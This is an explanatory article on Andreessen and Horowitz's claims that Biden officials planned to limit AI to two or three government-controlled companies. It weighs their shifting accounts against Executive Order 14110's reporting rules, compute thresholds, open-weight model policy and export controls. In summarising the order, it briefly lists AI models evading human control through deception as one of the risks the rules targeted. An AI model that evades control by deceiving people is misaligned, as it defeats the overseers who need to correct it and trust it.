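# Andreessen Horowitz's claims that the Biden administration planned to control AI

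## What did Andreessen and Horowitz say they were told?

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz are American technology investors who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In May 2024 they met senior officials of President Joe Biden's administration in Washington and discussed artificial intelligence (AI). They have since said in several interviews that the officials meant to leave AI to two or three large companies under government control and to keep start-ups out. Both men endorsed Donald Trump for president in July 2024 and gave Biden's AI policy as one of their main reasons. Much of what the public knows about the meetings comes from the two men, and their account changed as they retold it.

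Andreessen helped create Mosaic, the first widely used web browser, and then co-founded the browser company Netscape. He supported Democratic candidates for president from Bill Clinton in 1996 to Hillary Clinton in 2016, except when he backed the Republican Mitt Romney, which he called a "brief detour" in a Hoover Institution interview. He and Horowitz launched a16z in 2009, and by early 2025 it managed more than $40 billion. Andreessen has since become an adviser to Trump. *Beyond P(doom)*, a podcast from the Washington think tank CSIS, introduces him as a member of the president's council on science and technology.

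A venture capital firm raises money from large investors to buy shares in young companies. Most of these companies fail or stay small, so the firm depends on the few that become very big. The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump* lists Airbnb, Instagram, Slack and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase among a16z's successes. Rules that kept new companies out of AI would hurt such a firm directly. *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) called start-ups "Little Tech", as opposed to the largest technology companies, and described bad government policy as the greatest threat to them. Andreessen's interests extend beyond start-ups, since he has also sat on Meta's board for years, as Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* points out.

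The terms "frontier model" and "open-weight model" recur in the dispute. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and training one takes so much computing power that few companies can pay for it. Training produces the model's weights, or parameters, a huge set of numbers that determine how it responds. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights, and anyone can run or alter the resulting open-weight model. This lets a start-up build a product on a model it couldn't afford to train. Open weights can also strengthen cyber defenders and stop a few companies from monopolising AI, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). But a developer cannot recall a model that people have already copied, even if criminals use it.

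Frontier models cost so much that an official could expect only a few companies to build them without wanting the government to enforce that outcome. So it matters a lot whether the officials were predicting this outcome or announcing a policy to enforce it.

### The a16z podcast, July 2024

Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) gave their first account of the meetings about two months later, on 16 July 2024, in *Trump Vs. Biden*, an episode of their own podcast. They spent about 90 minutes comparing the two candidates' policies on start-ups and endorsed Trump. Fortune (2024) reported that they meant the episode to explain the endorsement to partners, friends and family.

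On AI, their main target was Executive Order 14110, which Biden issued in October 2023. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* says the order told AI companies to test new models for safety and share the results with the government. Andreessen said the administration was going to create "an OPEC of AI", a reference to the group of oil-exporting countries that coordinates production. He asked, "Is this ignorance or is this malevolence?" He said officials either did not understand what they were doing or were setting up a cartel on purpose.

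In remarks that Techdirt quotes at length, Horowitz said people in "the inner core of the White House" were sure "that startups aren't going to be important" and "that only a few companies will be able to field big models". He thought they were wrong, and joked that they had apparently never heard of distillation, a technique in which developers train a smaller, cheaper model on the outputs of a larger one. He was complaining about a mistaken forecast. If the officials had simply told him that start-ups would not be allowed, distillation would have been irrelevant, because a cheaper way to build a model does not help a company that the government forbids.

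Andreessen and Horowitz had argued to the administration that regulating AI as a technology, instead of regulating its uses, could end in bans on parts of mathematics. In July, Andreessen gave the White House's reply, which he called "verbatim". According to him, officials said they had "classified whole entire areas of physics in the nuclear era" and that the research had vanished. They said they could do so again, and would classify any area of mathematics they thought was "leading in a bad direction". Classified research is a state secret that only people with official clearance may see or work on.

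Neither Fortune's report nor the long passages in Techdirt include an instruction not to start AI companies. Andreessen's question about ignorance or malevolence also fits poorly with the later versions. If officials had told him in May that they intended to have two or three companies and control them, he already knew the answer in July. He may have meant the question rhetorically, or he may have been asking about the people who drafted the order rather than the officials he met. He may also have held some of the story back. Still, if the White House had told him flatly that start-ups were finished, that would have been the best possible evidence for the argument he was making that day.

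### Joe Rogan's show, November 2024

In an earlier appearance on *The Joe Rogan Experience* in July 2023, ten months before the Washington meetings of May 2024, Andreessen described conversations with policymakers in which the government was "very much hating the tech companies right now" (Fortune, 2023). He added that the same people talked quite differently once China came up. So he went into the meetings with a settled view of how Washington felt about his industry.

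The better-known episode came out on 26 November 2024, three weeks after Trump's victory. In Speak AI's machine transcript, *#2234*, the passage on the meetings comes at about two hours and 45 minutes. Andreessen called them "the most alarming meetings I've ever been in" and said officials told the investors they planned to have "a small number of large companies", which the government would completely regulate and control. He said officials "told us" not even to start start-ups, because "there's no way that we're gonna permit that to happen". He quoted them as saying that "this is already over", that there would be two or three companies, and that "we're gonna control them". When Rogan asked what one does after such a meeting, Andreessen said you go and endorse Donald Trump.

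A second transcription, in Legal Insurrection's *Tech Billionaire Tells Joe Rogan the Govt. Plan ‘to Control AI’* (2024), matches the machine transcript on every important point. In both, Andreessen introduces the plan as "basically" full government control and adds "like this sort of thing" before describing what officials "told us". He was talking quickly and informally, and a listener cannot be sure where his summary ends and the officials' own words begin.

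Andreessen had already given a theory of the administration's motives about eighteen minutes before he reached the meetings, when Rogan asked him why it would want to kill AI. He answered that it wanted control. A government that wants to control a technology, he said, would "bless a small set of large companies with a cartel", bind those companies to itself through regulation, and stop start-ups from entering. He called this regulatory capture, in which regulation ends up serving the established companies it is meant to restrain. He used banking as his model, saying that after the 2008 financial crisis Congress passed a law to deal with banks that were too big to fail, and the cost of complying with it made those banks bigger and reduced the number of new ones to zero. He added that the heads of some large AI companies wanted the same protection because they feared that a16z would "fund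 a startup that's gonna eat their lunch".

All of this was Andreessen's own analysis. The plan he then attributed to the officials had the same parts: a few large companies, government control and no start-ups. The transcript doesn't show whether the officials described the arrangement he feared and his theory grew out of what they said, or whether he heard a vaguer statement and filled it in with a theory he already held.

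A writer at the conservative blog Power Line (2024), who watched the whole episode and sympathised with Andreessen, still found it "not at all clear" whether someone from the administration had laid out a plan to control AI, and if so who. Other retellings went further than Andreessen had. Legal Insurrection wrote that he "walked out" of the talks in horror, though he had only spoken of what one does on leaving a meeting like that.

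### Bari Weiss and Ross Douthat, December 2024 and January 2025

Two weeks later Andreessen told the story again on *Honestly*, a podcast hosted by Bari Weiss, the journalist who founded the online publication The Free Press. The Free Press disclosed that he and his wife had been small early investors in it. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) dates the meetings to May and reports that he called them "absolutely horrifying". Its summary, that he "walked away believing" officials endorsed government control of AI, is more cautious than the account he gave Rogan.

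Andreessen told Weiss that officials had advised the firm not to fund AI start-ups, because AI would belong to two or three big companies working closely with the government. While describing how the government would shelter and direct those companies, he said "I'm paraphrasing". On Rogan's show he had attributed much the same statements to the officials without saying that he was paraphrasing. Readers should therefore not treat the sentences about control as quotations. The aside does not show that he made anything up, since people usually paraphrase when they recall a meeting from seven months earlier.

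Andreessen did not mention the physics remark when he described the meetings on Rogan's show, but here he included it as part of an exchange with the officials. He said he had objected that the government could not restrict mathematics that was already public. He said the officials replied that during the Cold War they had "classified entire areas of physics" and taken them out of the research community, and that they could do the same with the mathematics of AI if they decided they needed to.

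The last of the four accounts, and the fullest and tidiest, was Andreessen's interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, released on 17 January 2025, three days before Trump took office. The newspaper later republished it as *How Democrats Drove Silicon Valley Into Trump's Arms* (2025). Andreessen said officials had told them they would make sure that AI was limited to two or three large companies, which the government would directly regulate and control, and that there would be no start-ups. He now added that the officials had said people would no longer be able to simply write code and release it on the internet. When he and Horowitz asked how anyone could ban open-source AI, he said, the officials replied with the story about physics.

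### How the claims changed

Put side by side, the accounts contain five separate claims, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The claim about the number of companies changed the most. In the July 2024 account, officials believed that only a few companies would manage to build big models. In the November account, they said there would be two or three. The later wording could still be a blunt forecast, and it describes a policy only when combined with Andreessen's claim that the government would not permit any others.

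That refusal is the most serious of the five claims because it would mean that officials intended to shut a lawful business out of a market. It first appeared in November, after the election, and remained in later accounts. In July, Horowitz described officials as dismissing start-ups as unimportant, which is much weaker than forbidding them. If an official told two investors that AI start-ups had no chance, they might come away with either impression, particularly if they arrived expecting hostility.

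Andreessen's account of government control changed in a similar way. In July, he treated a cartel as the likely effect of an executive order and wondered whether anyone intended it. From November, he presented control as the officials' declared aim. "Control" can also mean different things. Banks and drug companies are regulated in detail but still make their own business decisions, whereas Andreessen told Rogan about chief executives who must do whatever a cabinet secretary tells them. It is unclear from his accounts of the meetings which kind of control the officials had in mind.

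The claim about limits on open models is the least documented. Andreessen stated it outright only to Douthat, and did not mention it when he described the meetings on Rogan's show. The other accounts imply it through the remark about physics, since a government that classified the mathematics of AI could hardly let companies publish their models' weights. In 2024 the two founders spoke of what the administration was planning to do, but by April 2026 the firm was describing limits on open models as something that had already happened. a16z's *Ben Horowitz* (2026), an introduction to a talk on open-source AI, states that Biden's team "played Manhattan Project with closed models", a reference to the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb.

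The remark about physics has the best support of the five. Andreessen reported it within about two months of the meetings and repeated it in two later interviews, and Horowitz has confirmed it separately. In *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz*, recorded on 13 February 2026, AWG (2026) asked him what he had heard. Horowitz said he had himself argued that AI is mathematics, so restricting models amounts to outlawing some mathematics. By his account, the official answered, "Yes, we can do that", and added that the government had done so with nuclear physics in the 1940s and that some of the work was still secret. Horowitz said he was shocked and that he did not know what the government had actually classified.

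The details vary even here. Horowitz says he raised the point about mathematics, while Andreessen told Weiss that he himself had. The period is the "nuclear era" in one telling, the Cold War in another and the 1940s in a third. The July wording, which Andreessen called verbatim, is longer and more menacing than the sentence Horowitz remembers. Such small differences are normal among honest witnesses, and the accounts are consistent enough that an official, told that the government cannot restrict mathematics, probably did say something close to "it can and once did". That would be a claim about the government's power, not an announcement that it planned to use it.

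Andreessen also used figures loosely in these months. He told Rogan that political censorship through AI could be "a 1000 times worse" than censorship on social media, and a few weeks later he told Weiss it was "a million times more dangerous".

### Who was at the meetings

On the July 2024 podcast, Horowitz said that he and Andreessen had met with Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff; Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser; Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary; "and so forth". He said they had also tried to see Biden but failed. The passage quoted by Techdirt gives no dates, so it does not establish that all three officials attended the May 2024 meetings or that they were in the same room.

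Neither man names the person who spoke of two or three companies, told them not to start start-ups, or made the comparison with physics in any of these accounts. Andreessen nearly always said "they". Horowitz said "he" in 2026, which points away from Raimondo but could mean Zients, Sullivan or many others. TechCrunch reports that Andreessen also complained to Weiss about young staff who were "radicalized" and "out for blood". That description fits none of the three office-holders, so some of what alarmed him may have come from more junior people, whose opinions would be weaker evidence of what the president intended to do.

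The two men may have withheld the officials' names out of courtesy, or because the meetings were private. But on the same podcast they complained by name about Gary Gensler, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. Gensler had turned down at least half a dozen requests to meet them.

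## What did Biden's AI rules require, and why did a16z oppose them?

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, had been public for about half a year before the May 2024 meetings. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, and it can bind private companies only where an existing law gives the president power over them. In *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, Harris and Jaikaran (2024) counted more than 100 specific actions that the order assigned to over 50 federal bodies. Few of these applied directly to developers of AI models, and the most important that did was the reporting requirement in section 4.2.

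### Who had to report, and what

Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks included helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power.

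Developers had to report their current and planned training, how they protected it from attack, who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded those weights. They also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour, and explain what they had done in response. Until the government issued guidance on testing, Section 4.2 covered only the tests a company had chosen to run, although news reports often describe the order as making companies test their models.

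In practice, who had to report depended on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because nobody can check a model's abilities before it exists. The order set the threshold at more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, it was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. The reporting rules also covered a computing cluster if its machines sat in one data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days, so the rules covered facilities that could train a reportable model within weeks.

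These figures were provisional, and section 4.2 required the commerce secretary to replace them and keep them up to date. The Commerce Department first issued a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024. Its Bureau of Industry and Security then proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September.

Under the proposal, a company would have had to email the Bureau every quarter if it was conducting a covered training run or acquiring a covered cluster, or planned to do either within six months. The Bureau would have replied with questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company with nothing left to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop. The Bureau promised to keep the answers confidential. It also slightly widened the reporting duty by adding "other information" about safety, reliability and national security risks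 to the subjects listed in the order.

| | Executive Order 14110 | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Most models | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10²³ operations | More than 10²³ operations, through a separate survey |
| Computing clusters | 10²⁰ operations per second, links over 100 gigabits per second, one data centre | More than 10²⁰ operations per second, links over 300 gigabits per second, any number of sites |

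### What the Defense Production Act allowed

The Bureau based the reporting requirement on section 705 of the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. The law firm Covington's *Adjusting Certain Delegations* (2026) describes the Act as traditionally the primary federal means of managing and supporting defence production. Other parts of the Act, which the Bureau did not rely on, let the president make companies put government contracts ahead of other work and allocate materials, services and facilities, and let the government pay for new production through loans and purchases.

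A power to demand information is much weaker than a power to license, ban or allocate. Licensing makes an activity illegal until the government approves it, and allocation lets officials decide who gets something scarce, such as advanced chips. A company that receives a demand for information has to answer, but it still makes its own decisions. A developer could have reported alarming test results to the Commerce Department and released the model the next day without breaking section 4.2.

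The order did not require a licence to train or release a model, limit the number of AI companies or ban publishing weights. It also gave officials no say over a developer's products. The closest it came to a prohibition was an instruction to the Commerce Department, under a separate emergency-powers law, to propose rules that would stop American cloud companies from supplying foreign resellers who failed to report large training runs by foreigners.

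Other parts of the order suggest that the administration did not mean to leave AI to two or three companies. Section 5.3 directed agencies to promote competition in AI and create opportunities for small businesses. The order also set up a pilot programme to give researchers computing power, data and models, according to *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next?*, an explainer from ARI, an advocacy group that supports AI safeguards.

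A suspicious reader could still find reasons to worry in the text. Section 4.4 asked the homeland security secretary to recommend ways of "regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication, or use" of models that might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That could have led to licensing. The Bureau also wrote that the government must be ready to make sure the defence industry could get the models it needed. The Defense Production Act has stronger powers for that purpose, but officials would have had to make a further decision to use them.

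Some critics thought that even the demand for information stretched the Act. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, noted that Biden had used a Cold War law for rules on testing and reporting. According to ARI, some Republicans in Congress called this a flawed application of the law. The Bureau answered that makers of aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software were already building AI into their products, so the government had to know whether the models were reliable and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. That plausibly justifies questions about security. It is less clear that it justifies every question about what a model might help a terrorist do, although the Bureau argued that the defence industry had to prepare for that too.

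### Which models crossed the threshold

Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in July 2024, shows how high the threshold was. A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens, where tokens are the words and pieces of words that the model learns from. The factor of 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes roughly one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameter takes about four more operations. The Bureau's proposal likewise counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations.

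Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

That is 38% of the threshold, so Meta could have trained one of the largest open-weight models of its time without having to report it on that basis, though it might have had to report its computing clusters. Meta would have had to train a model of the same size on about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. A start-up that trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens would have used about 8.4 × 10²² operations, roughly 1/1,200 of the threshold.

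In September 2024 the Bureau estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters, and described them as "well-resourced technology companies". It said the threshold for models was above "all or virtually all models in use".

This would have changed as developers used more compute. If a developer's largest training run grew fourfold every year, it would cross the threshold in about eight months starting from the scale of Llama 3.1 405B, or in a little over three years starting from 10²⁴ operations. Chips also get cheaper, so more companies can afford a given number of operations on the same budget. The Bureau expected the number of covered companies to grow for this reason, but said the commerce secretary would update the thresholds, which "may limit the number" of newly affected companies. Section 4.2 did not require the secretary to raise them, however, and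 a future secretary could have lowered them.

It was also unclear whether the order applied to start-ups that adapt other companies' models. The order covered "any model" trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which, read literally, might include a large open-weight model that a start-up had altered with a little extra training. The proposed rule referred to a company's own training run, so it would have excluded most of these start-ups.

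Writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar questioned the use of computing thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (2024). Horowitz objected on practical grounds, arguing that a compute threshold was too difficult to enforce, according to Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024). His concern was reasonable, because outsiders cannot easily see how many operations went into a model and a developer could understate the figure. Reports on computing clusters would have given officials a partial check. But if the rule was as hard to enforce as Horowitz argued, it would also have been a poor tool for controlling the industry.

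### Start-ups and the cost of compliance

In November 2023, soon after Biden signed the order, a16z sent him a letter raising concerns about it. The signatories included Amjad Masad of the coding company Replit, Arthur Mensch of the French AI developer Mistral and Tobi Lütke of the e-commerce company Shopify, according to the Maine newspaper the Press Herald. Martin Casado, a general partner at a16z, told reporters that making AI companies report to the government would probably make new technology harder and more expensive to develop.

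This complaint drew on the theory of regulatory capture that Andreessen later explained to Rogan. In their July 2024 manifesto, Andreessen and Horowitz applied the theory to successful companies in general, which they said "pull the rope ladder up behind them". The manifesto does not mention Executive Order 14110, compute thresholds or open models, but Horowitz had already applied the theory to the order in February, when he told Axios that parts of it were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture".

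He had some reason to suspect the largest AI developers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for a licensing regime when he testified to Congress in May 2023, and such a regime would have suited a company that could afford lawyers and safety staff. Supporters of open-source AI told Axios that companies with closed models had disproportionate influence on the early debate. Horowitz partly blamed his own firm for not participating enough. In a Wall Street Journal opinion article, a16z also objected to the AI Safety and Security Board, which the order had established, and asked for "little tech" to be included. The board could only advise, but a16z could fairly complain if the advice came mostly from large companies.

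Even so, the order did not adopt Altman's licensing proposal, and its threshold exempted the small companies that a16z said it was defending. Regulatory capture usually works through fixed costs, which burden small companies more than large ones. A rule that applies only to the largest training runs puts the burden on large companies instead, at least at first.

Reporting also seems to have taken little work for the companies that had to do it. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, has said that some chief executives put it at one day of employee work. Buchanan was defending the administration's own policy, and he did not name the executives. The Bureau gave a higher estimate for its proposed rule, 5,000 hours a year for all companies together. That is about 333 hours each (42 eight-hour days) if 15 companies had to report, or 1,000 hours each if only five did. The executives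 may have had the January 2024 survey in mind, not the quarterly reports that the Bureau proposed later.

Both figures are tiny compared with the cost of training. If a leading 2024 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs around $140 million. At an assumed $200 an hour, the Bureau's 5,000 hours would cost the whole industry $1 million a year.

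Casado made a better argument when he told the Press Herald that people who wanted to build AI had learned from the order that regulation could come sooner than they had thought. Someone who invests in a start-up for ten years cares about future rules as well as current paperwork, so the low cost of a report does not answer that worry. But nobody had yet written those future laws, and a16z often argued as if the order already contained them.

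### Open models and the "black box"

Section 4.6 of the order dealt with open-weight models. It said that publishing weights could bring "substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks", because users could remove a model's safeguards. It required a public consultation and a report to the president with recommendations. Critics feared that this was the first step towards restrictions, but the resulting report by the NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, found too little evidence to justify restrictions.

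The reporting requirement did not forbid open models either, but it suited them poorly because it asked developers how they protected their weights, and open developers publish theirs. In *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, the computer scientists Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani called the order "good news on paper" for openness but warned that much depended on the details.

Casado (2023) made the firm's fullest case for open models in *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, submitted to a Senate forum in December 2023. He argued that restricting them would let a few large corporations decide the future of AI, shut out university researchers who could not afford to train large models, and help China overtake the United States. Much of this is persuasive against compulsory licences or a ban on open models, the statement's main targets. It has much less force against the reporting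 requirement, which Casado did not discuss.

Casado's argument about security was weaker. He compared open-source AI to peer review, in which thousands of people examine each line of code and find its flaws. But people cannot read a model's weights this way, which is why researchers call models "black boxes". Casado told the senators that recent advances had "now solved this problem".

The letter to Biden contained nearly the same claim. It said that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue" and had thereby ensured the integrity of open-source models. The firm repeated the statement to the British Parliament. It was false, and researchers said so. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of models, said it was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation", as quoted in If Anyone Builds It's *Do experts understand what’s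 going on inside AIs?*

That website belongs to authors who campaign about the dangers of AI, but the admissions it reports come from the other side of the debate. Casado admitted when pressed that the statement was not true. The programmer John Carmack, who had signed the letter, said he "hadn't proofread" it and called the claim "clearly incorrect", but added that he did not care much about the issue. In 2025 Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, still described the opacity of models as a serious problem.

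The error weakened a16z's case on its most important point. Engineers can't tell what a model will do by reading its weights, so testing is one of the main ways to discover that it can help someone build a weapon. If reading the weights were enough, the government would have less reason to ask for test results. Casado needed to claim only that open weights let outside researchers probe a model for themselves.

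### Regulating models or uses

Instead, a16z proposed that government "regulate harmful use, not model development". Fraud is illegal whether or not the criminal uses a language model, and on this view the law should punish the criminal rather than burden the developer of a general-purpose tool. The reasoning is that a developer cannot foresee every use of its model, and that rules about use leave start-ups free to experiment.

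This works well when the harm is limited and the police can find the person responsible, but less well if one user could cause a catastrophe, because punishment would come too late. Some risks also arise before anyone uses the model, such as a foreign government stealing its weights. The developer is often the first to know about these problems, so a government that wants early warning has to ask the developer. The reporting requirement did this without restricting what anyone could build, so it was a mild form of regulating models. People who accept a16z's general principle could still have supported it.

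### The revocation

The Biden administration never issued the final rule. Trump, who had promised during the campaign to cancel Executive Order 14110, revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. The White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) records that he used Executive Order 14148, on "harmful executive orders and actions". The same day, he froze unfinished regulations across the government, which stopped the Bureau's proposal. In another order that week, he told his advisers to review the policies that had resulted from Biden's order and to suspend or revoke any that hindered American dominance in AI. The Defense Production Act itself did not change.

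## Did officials say what Andreessen reports?

Executive Order 14110 did not let officials limit AI to two or three companies, but officials could still have told Andreessen and Horowitz in private that they intended to. Sullivan and Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, have talked publicly about their conversations with Andreessen. Sam Altman has denied that the leading AI companies had such an arrangement with the administration. Zients and Raimondo do not appear to have given accounts of the meetings.

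### What the other witnesses said

In *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025), an episode of the New York Times podcast The Ezra Klein Show, Klein played Buchanan a recording of Andreessen describing the plan. In this version, Andreessen said he had heard it from "very senior people in the White House" who were explaining what they would do in a second Biden term. Klein asked whether Buchanan had been part of that conversation. Buchanan said he did not know exactly, but he had met Andreessen once. Klein asked whether the account fitted that meeting. Buchanan said Andreessen had raised concerns about start-ups and competitiveness, and Buchanan then discussed the administration's record.

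Buchanan never said the account was false. A flat denial would have helped him, so the lack of one counts slightly in Andreessen's favour. But he may not have attended the conversation Andreessen had in mind, and officials often avoid describing private meetings even after they leave government.

Buchanan then said that "structural dynamics related to scaling laws" would push AI towards big companies, and that the administration had been pushing the other way. Scaling laws are the observed pattern that models improve steadily as developers use more compute and data, which favours whoever can pay for the most. Buchanan's forecast was much the same as the view Horowitz had attributed to the White House in July 2024.

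Buchanan also rejected the charge of regulatory capture. He said the leading companies had not known the reporting requirement was coming and "weren't all thrilled" about it, and that it really applied only to "the top couple labs". An official trying to reassure two start-up investors might well have told them that the rules would affect only two or three companies, and they could easily have remembered this as only two or three companies being allowed. That would explain the number, though no witness has said that it happened.

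Sullivan gave his version to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* in January 2025, three days before he left office as national security adviser. Axios reported that his conversation with Andreessen had "a very different tone". Sullivan said Andreessen argued that a national security adviser should not think only about the dangers of AI, but should also want the world to use American AI rather than another country's. Sullivan called this "a very fair point". He did not say what he had told Andreessen or when they spoke. Even if their conversation was friendly, Andreessen could have had an alarming one with someone else.

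In the same interview, Sullivan said the government would need a new kind of relationship with AI companies because they held so much power. He said this might mean guardrails, regulation and some government support, or "something more ambitious than that". He did not explain the phrase, which could cover anything from a large public investment to close control of a few companies. If he or a colleague speculated like this in front of Andreessen in May 2024, an investor in start-ups would have had good reason to worry. But Sullivan still described the matter as an open question eight months after the meetings, which is hard to explain if the White House had already settled on a plan.

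Altman disputed Andreessen's claim in December 2024 on *Honestly*, the podcast where Andreessen had made it shortly before. "I don't think it's true, I don't know what he's referencing", he told Weiss, according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. He said that OpenAI and other companies had met with the administration, but that nobody had ever proposed letting only a few companies build AI on condition that they obeyed. He doubted that the administration was competent enough to try.

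OpenAI would almost certainly have been one of the two or three companies, so Altman had a reason to deny the story, but he had little reason to protect Biden's officials. He praised Raimondo but called the administration "not that effective", and he had already confirmed that he would give $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, as TechCrunch reported. He was not at a16z's meetings, so his denial is evidence against a deal the companies knew about, but not against a plan officials had kept from them.

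No notes or recordings of the May 2024 meetings appear to have become public. The White House's published *Visitor Logs* can help establish who entered the building and when, but not what anyone said there. If officials took notes, the public can request them under the Presidential Records Act from January 2030, though confidential advice can stay closed for several years longer.

### What the administration did

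Andreessen says the officials were talking about a second term, which Biden never had. The administration's actions in 2023 and 2024 therefore can't prove him wrong, but they show which way policy was moving.

Buchanan spoke about this in June 2024, a few weeks after the meetings. In Washington AI Network's *Exclusive Interview* (2024), the host asked him whether the government would now set limits for frontier models. He answered that the order "doesn't limit what they can develop" and that he did not want to restrict AI's potential unduly. He also brought up an argument for concentration himself, saying that someone could argue China had an advantage because it could centralise its effort while the United States split its computing power among several companies. He preferred the American arrangement, which he called a "dynamic ecosystem". Officials do not always say in public what they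 say in private, but Buchanan could not have been responding to the two investors' claims, because they had not yet made them public.

Besides the order, he could point to other evidence on competition. He told Klein that a White House memo on buying AI had called on agencies to use a wide range of vendors. In January 2024 officials had also held a listening session on AI and competition policy with outside guests, including Nidhi Hegde of the American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group. The White House (2024) listed the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which both enforce competition law, among those attending. A government planning to create a cartel would have had little use for such a meeting, unless its departments disagreed.

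Still, the White House often turned to a small group of large companies. When Vice President Kamala Harris and other officials met AI chief executives in May 2023, they did not invite Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. An official said the meeting was for "companies currently leading in the space", according to Fortune (2023). ABC News' *Top AI business leaders meet with Biden administration* reported that top officials discussed data centres with executives from OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies in September 2024. A venture capitalist could reasonably have concluded that start-ups did not matter much to these officials. But Buchanan counted 15 companies that had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, far more than two or three.

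The AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, also depended on companies' cooperation. Buchanan said in June 2024 that companies had promised the institute early access to their models and that it would begin testing that summer. In August it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute had no power to block a release, and neither agreement prevented anyone else from building a model. Someone who believed Andreessen could still see the agreements as a sign that two big companies were working closely with the government.

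### Open models and export controls

Andreessen's claim about open models has better support. In October 2023 The Atlantic reported that the Commerce Department was considering restrictions on exports of general-purpose AI programs. Two months later Alan Estevez, the department's under secretary for industry and security, said of large language models that "we're having those discussions" and that he had a team working on the answer. Both the report and his remarks appear in the footnotes of the Open Source Initiative's *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024), a letter that civil society groups and researchers sent to Raimondo in March.

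Export controls restrict what people may send abroad, but they can also affect an American start-up that publishes its model's weights, because anyone in the world can download them. If the government forbade the export of an open-weight model, the developer could no longer safely publish it at home either. The letter warned that the licensing needed for such controls could hurt small firms most. Its signatories sent copies to Zients, Sullivan and Buchanan, so all three had been told about the problem two months before Andreessen and Horowitz came to Washington.

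In May 2024 the administration had not yet decided whether to restrict open-weight models. The NTIA had asked for comments on them in February and did not publish its report until 30 July. An official could therefore truthfully have told the investors in May that the government might restrict open models.

Buchanan told The Ezra Klein Show that the report found too little evidence for restrictions and concluded that open weights did a lot for innovation and that the government should keep watching as the technology improved. These conclusions are hard to reconcile with a decision in May that code could no longer be published freely. The founders' endorsement of Trump two weeks before the report came out seems unlikely to have softened it, since agencies usually spend months drafting and clearing such reports.

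A week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department did introduce export controls on model weights, in a rule called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Developers would have needed a licence to send the weights of the most powerful closed models to most countries. The threshold was again 10²⁶ operations of training compute. The rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model weaker than the best open one, so the controls would have loosened as open models improved. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, before companies had to comply.

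Both sides can cite this rule as evidence. It shows that Biden's officials were willing to treat the weights of a leading model as a sensitive technology that the government should keep from rivals. But they could also have used the rule to restrict open models, when they no longer faced an election, and they did not.

### Could the government classify mathematics?

Andreessen and Horowitz both say that an official compared AI to nuclear physics, parts of which the government had once made secret. The comparison is partly accurate. American physicists voluntarily began withholding papers on nuclear fission in 1940, and much of the subject disappeared from the journals during the war. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then created a category called "restricted data" for information about making and using atomic weapons, producing the nuclear material for them, and using that material to generate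 power.

Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but restricted data is secret from the moment it exists, unless the government releases it. Lawyers call it "born secret". The government has argued that this applies even to information that private citizens work out for themselves. In 1979 it persuaded a judge to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case after others published similar information.

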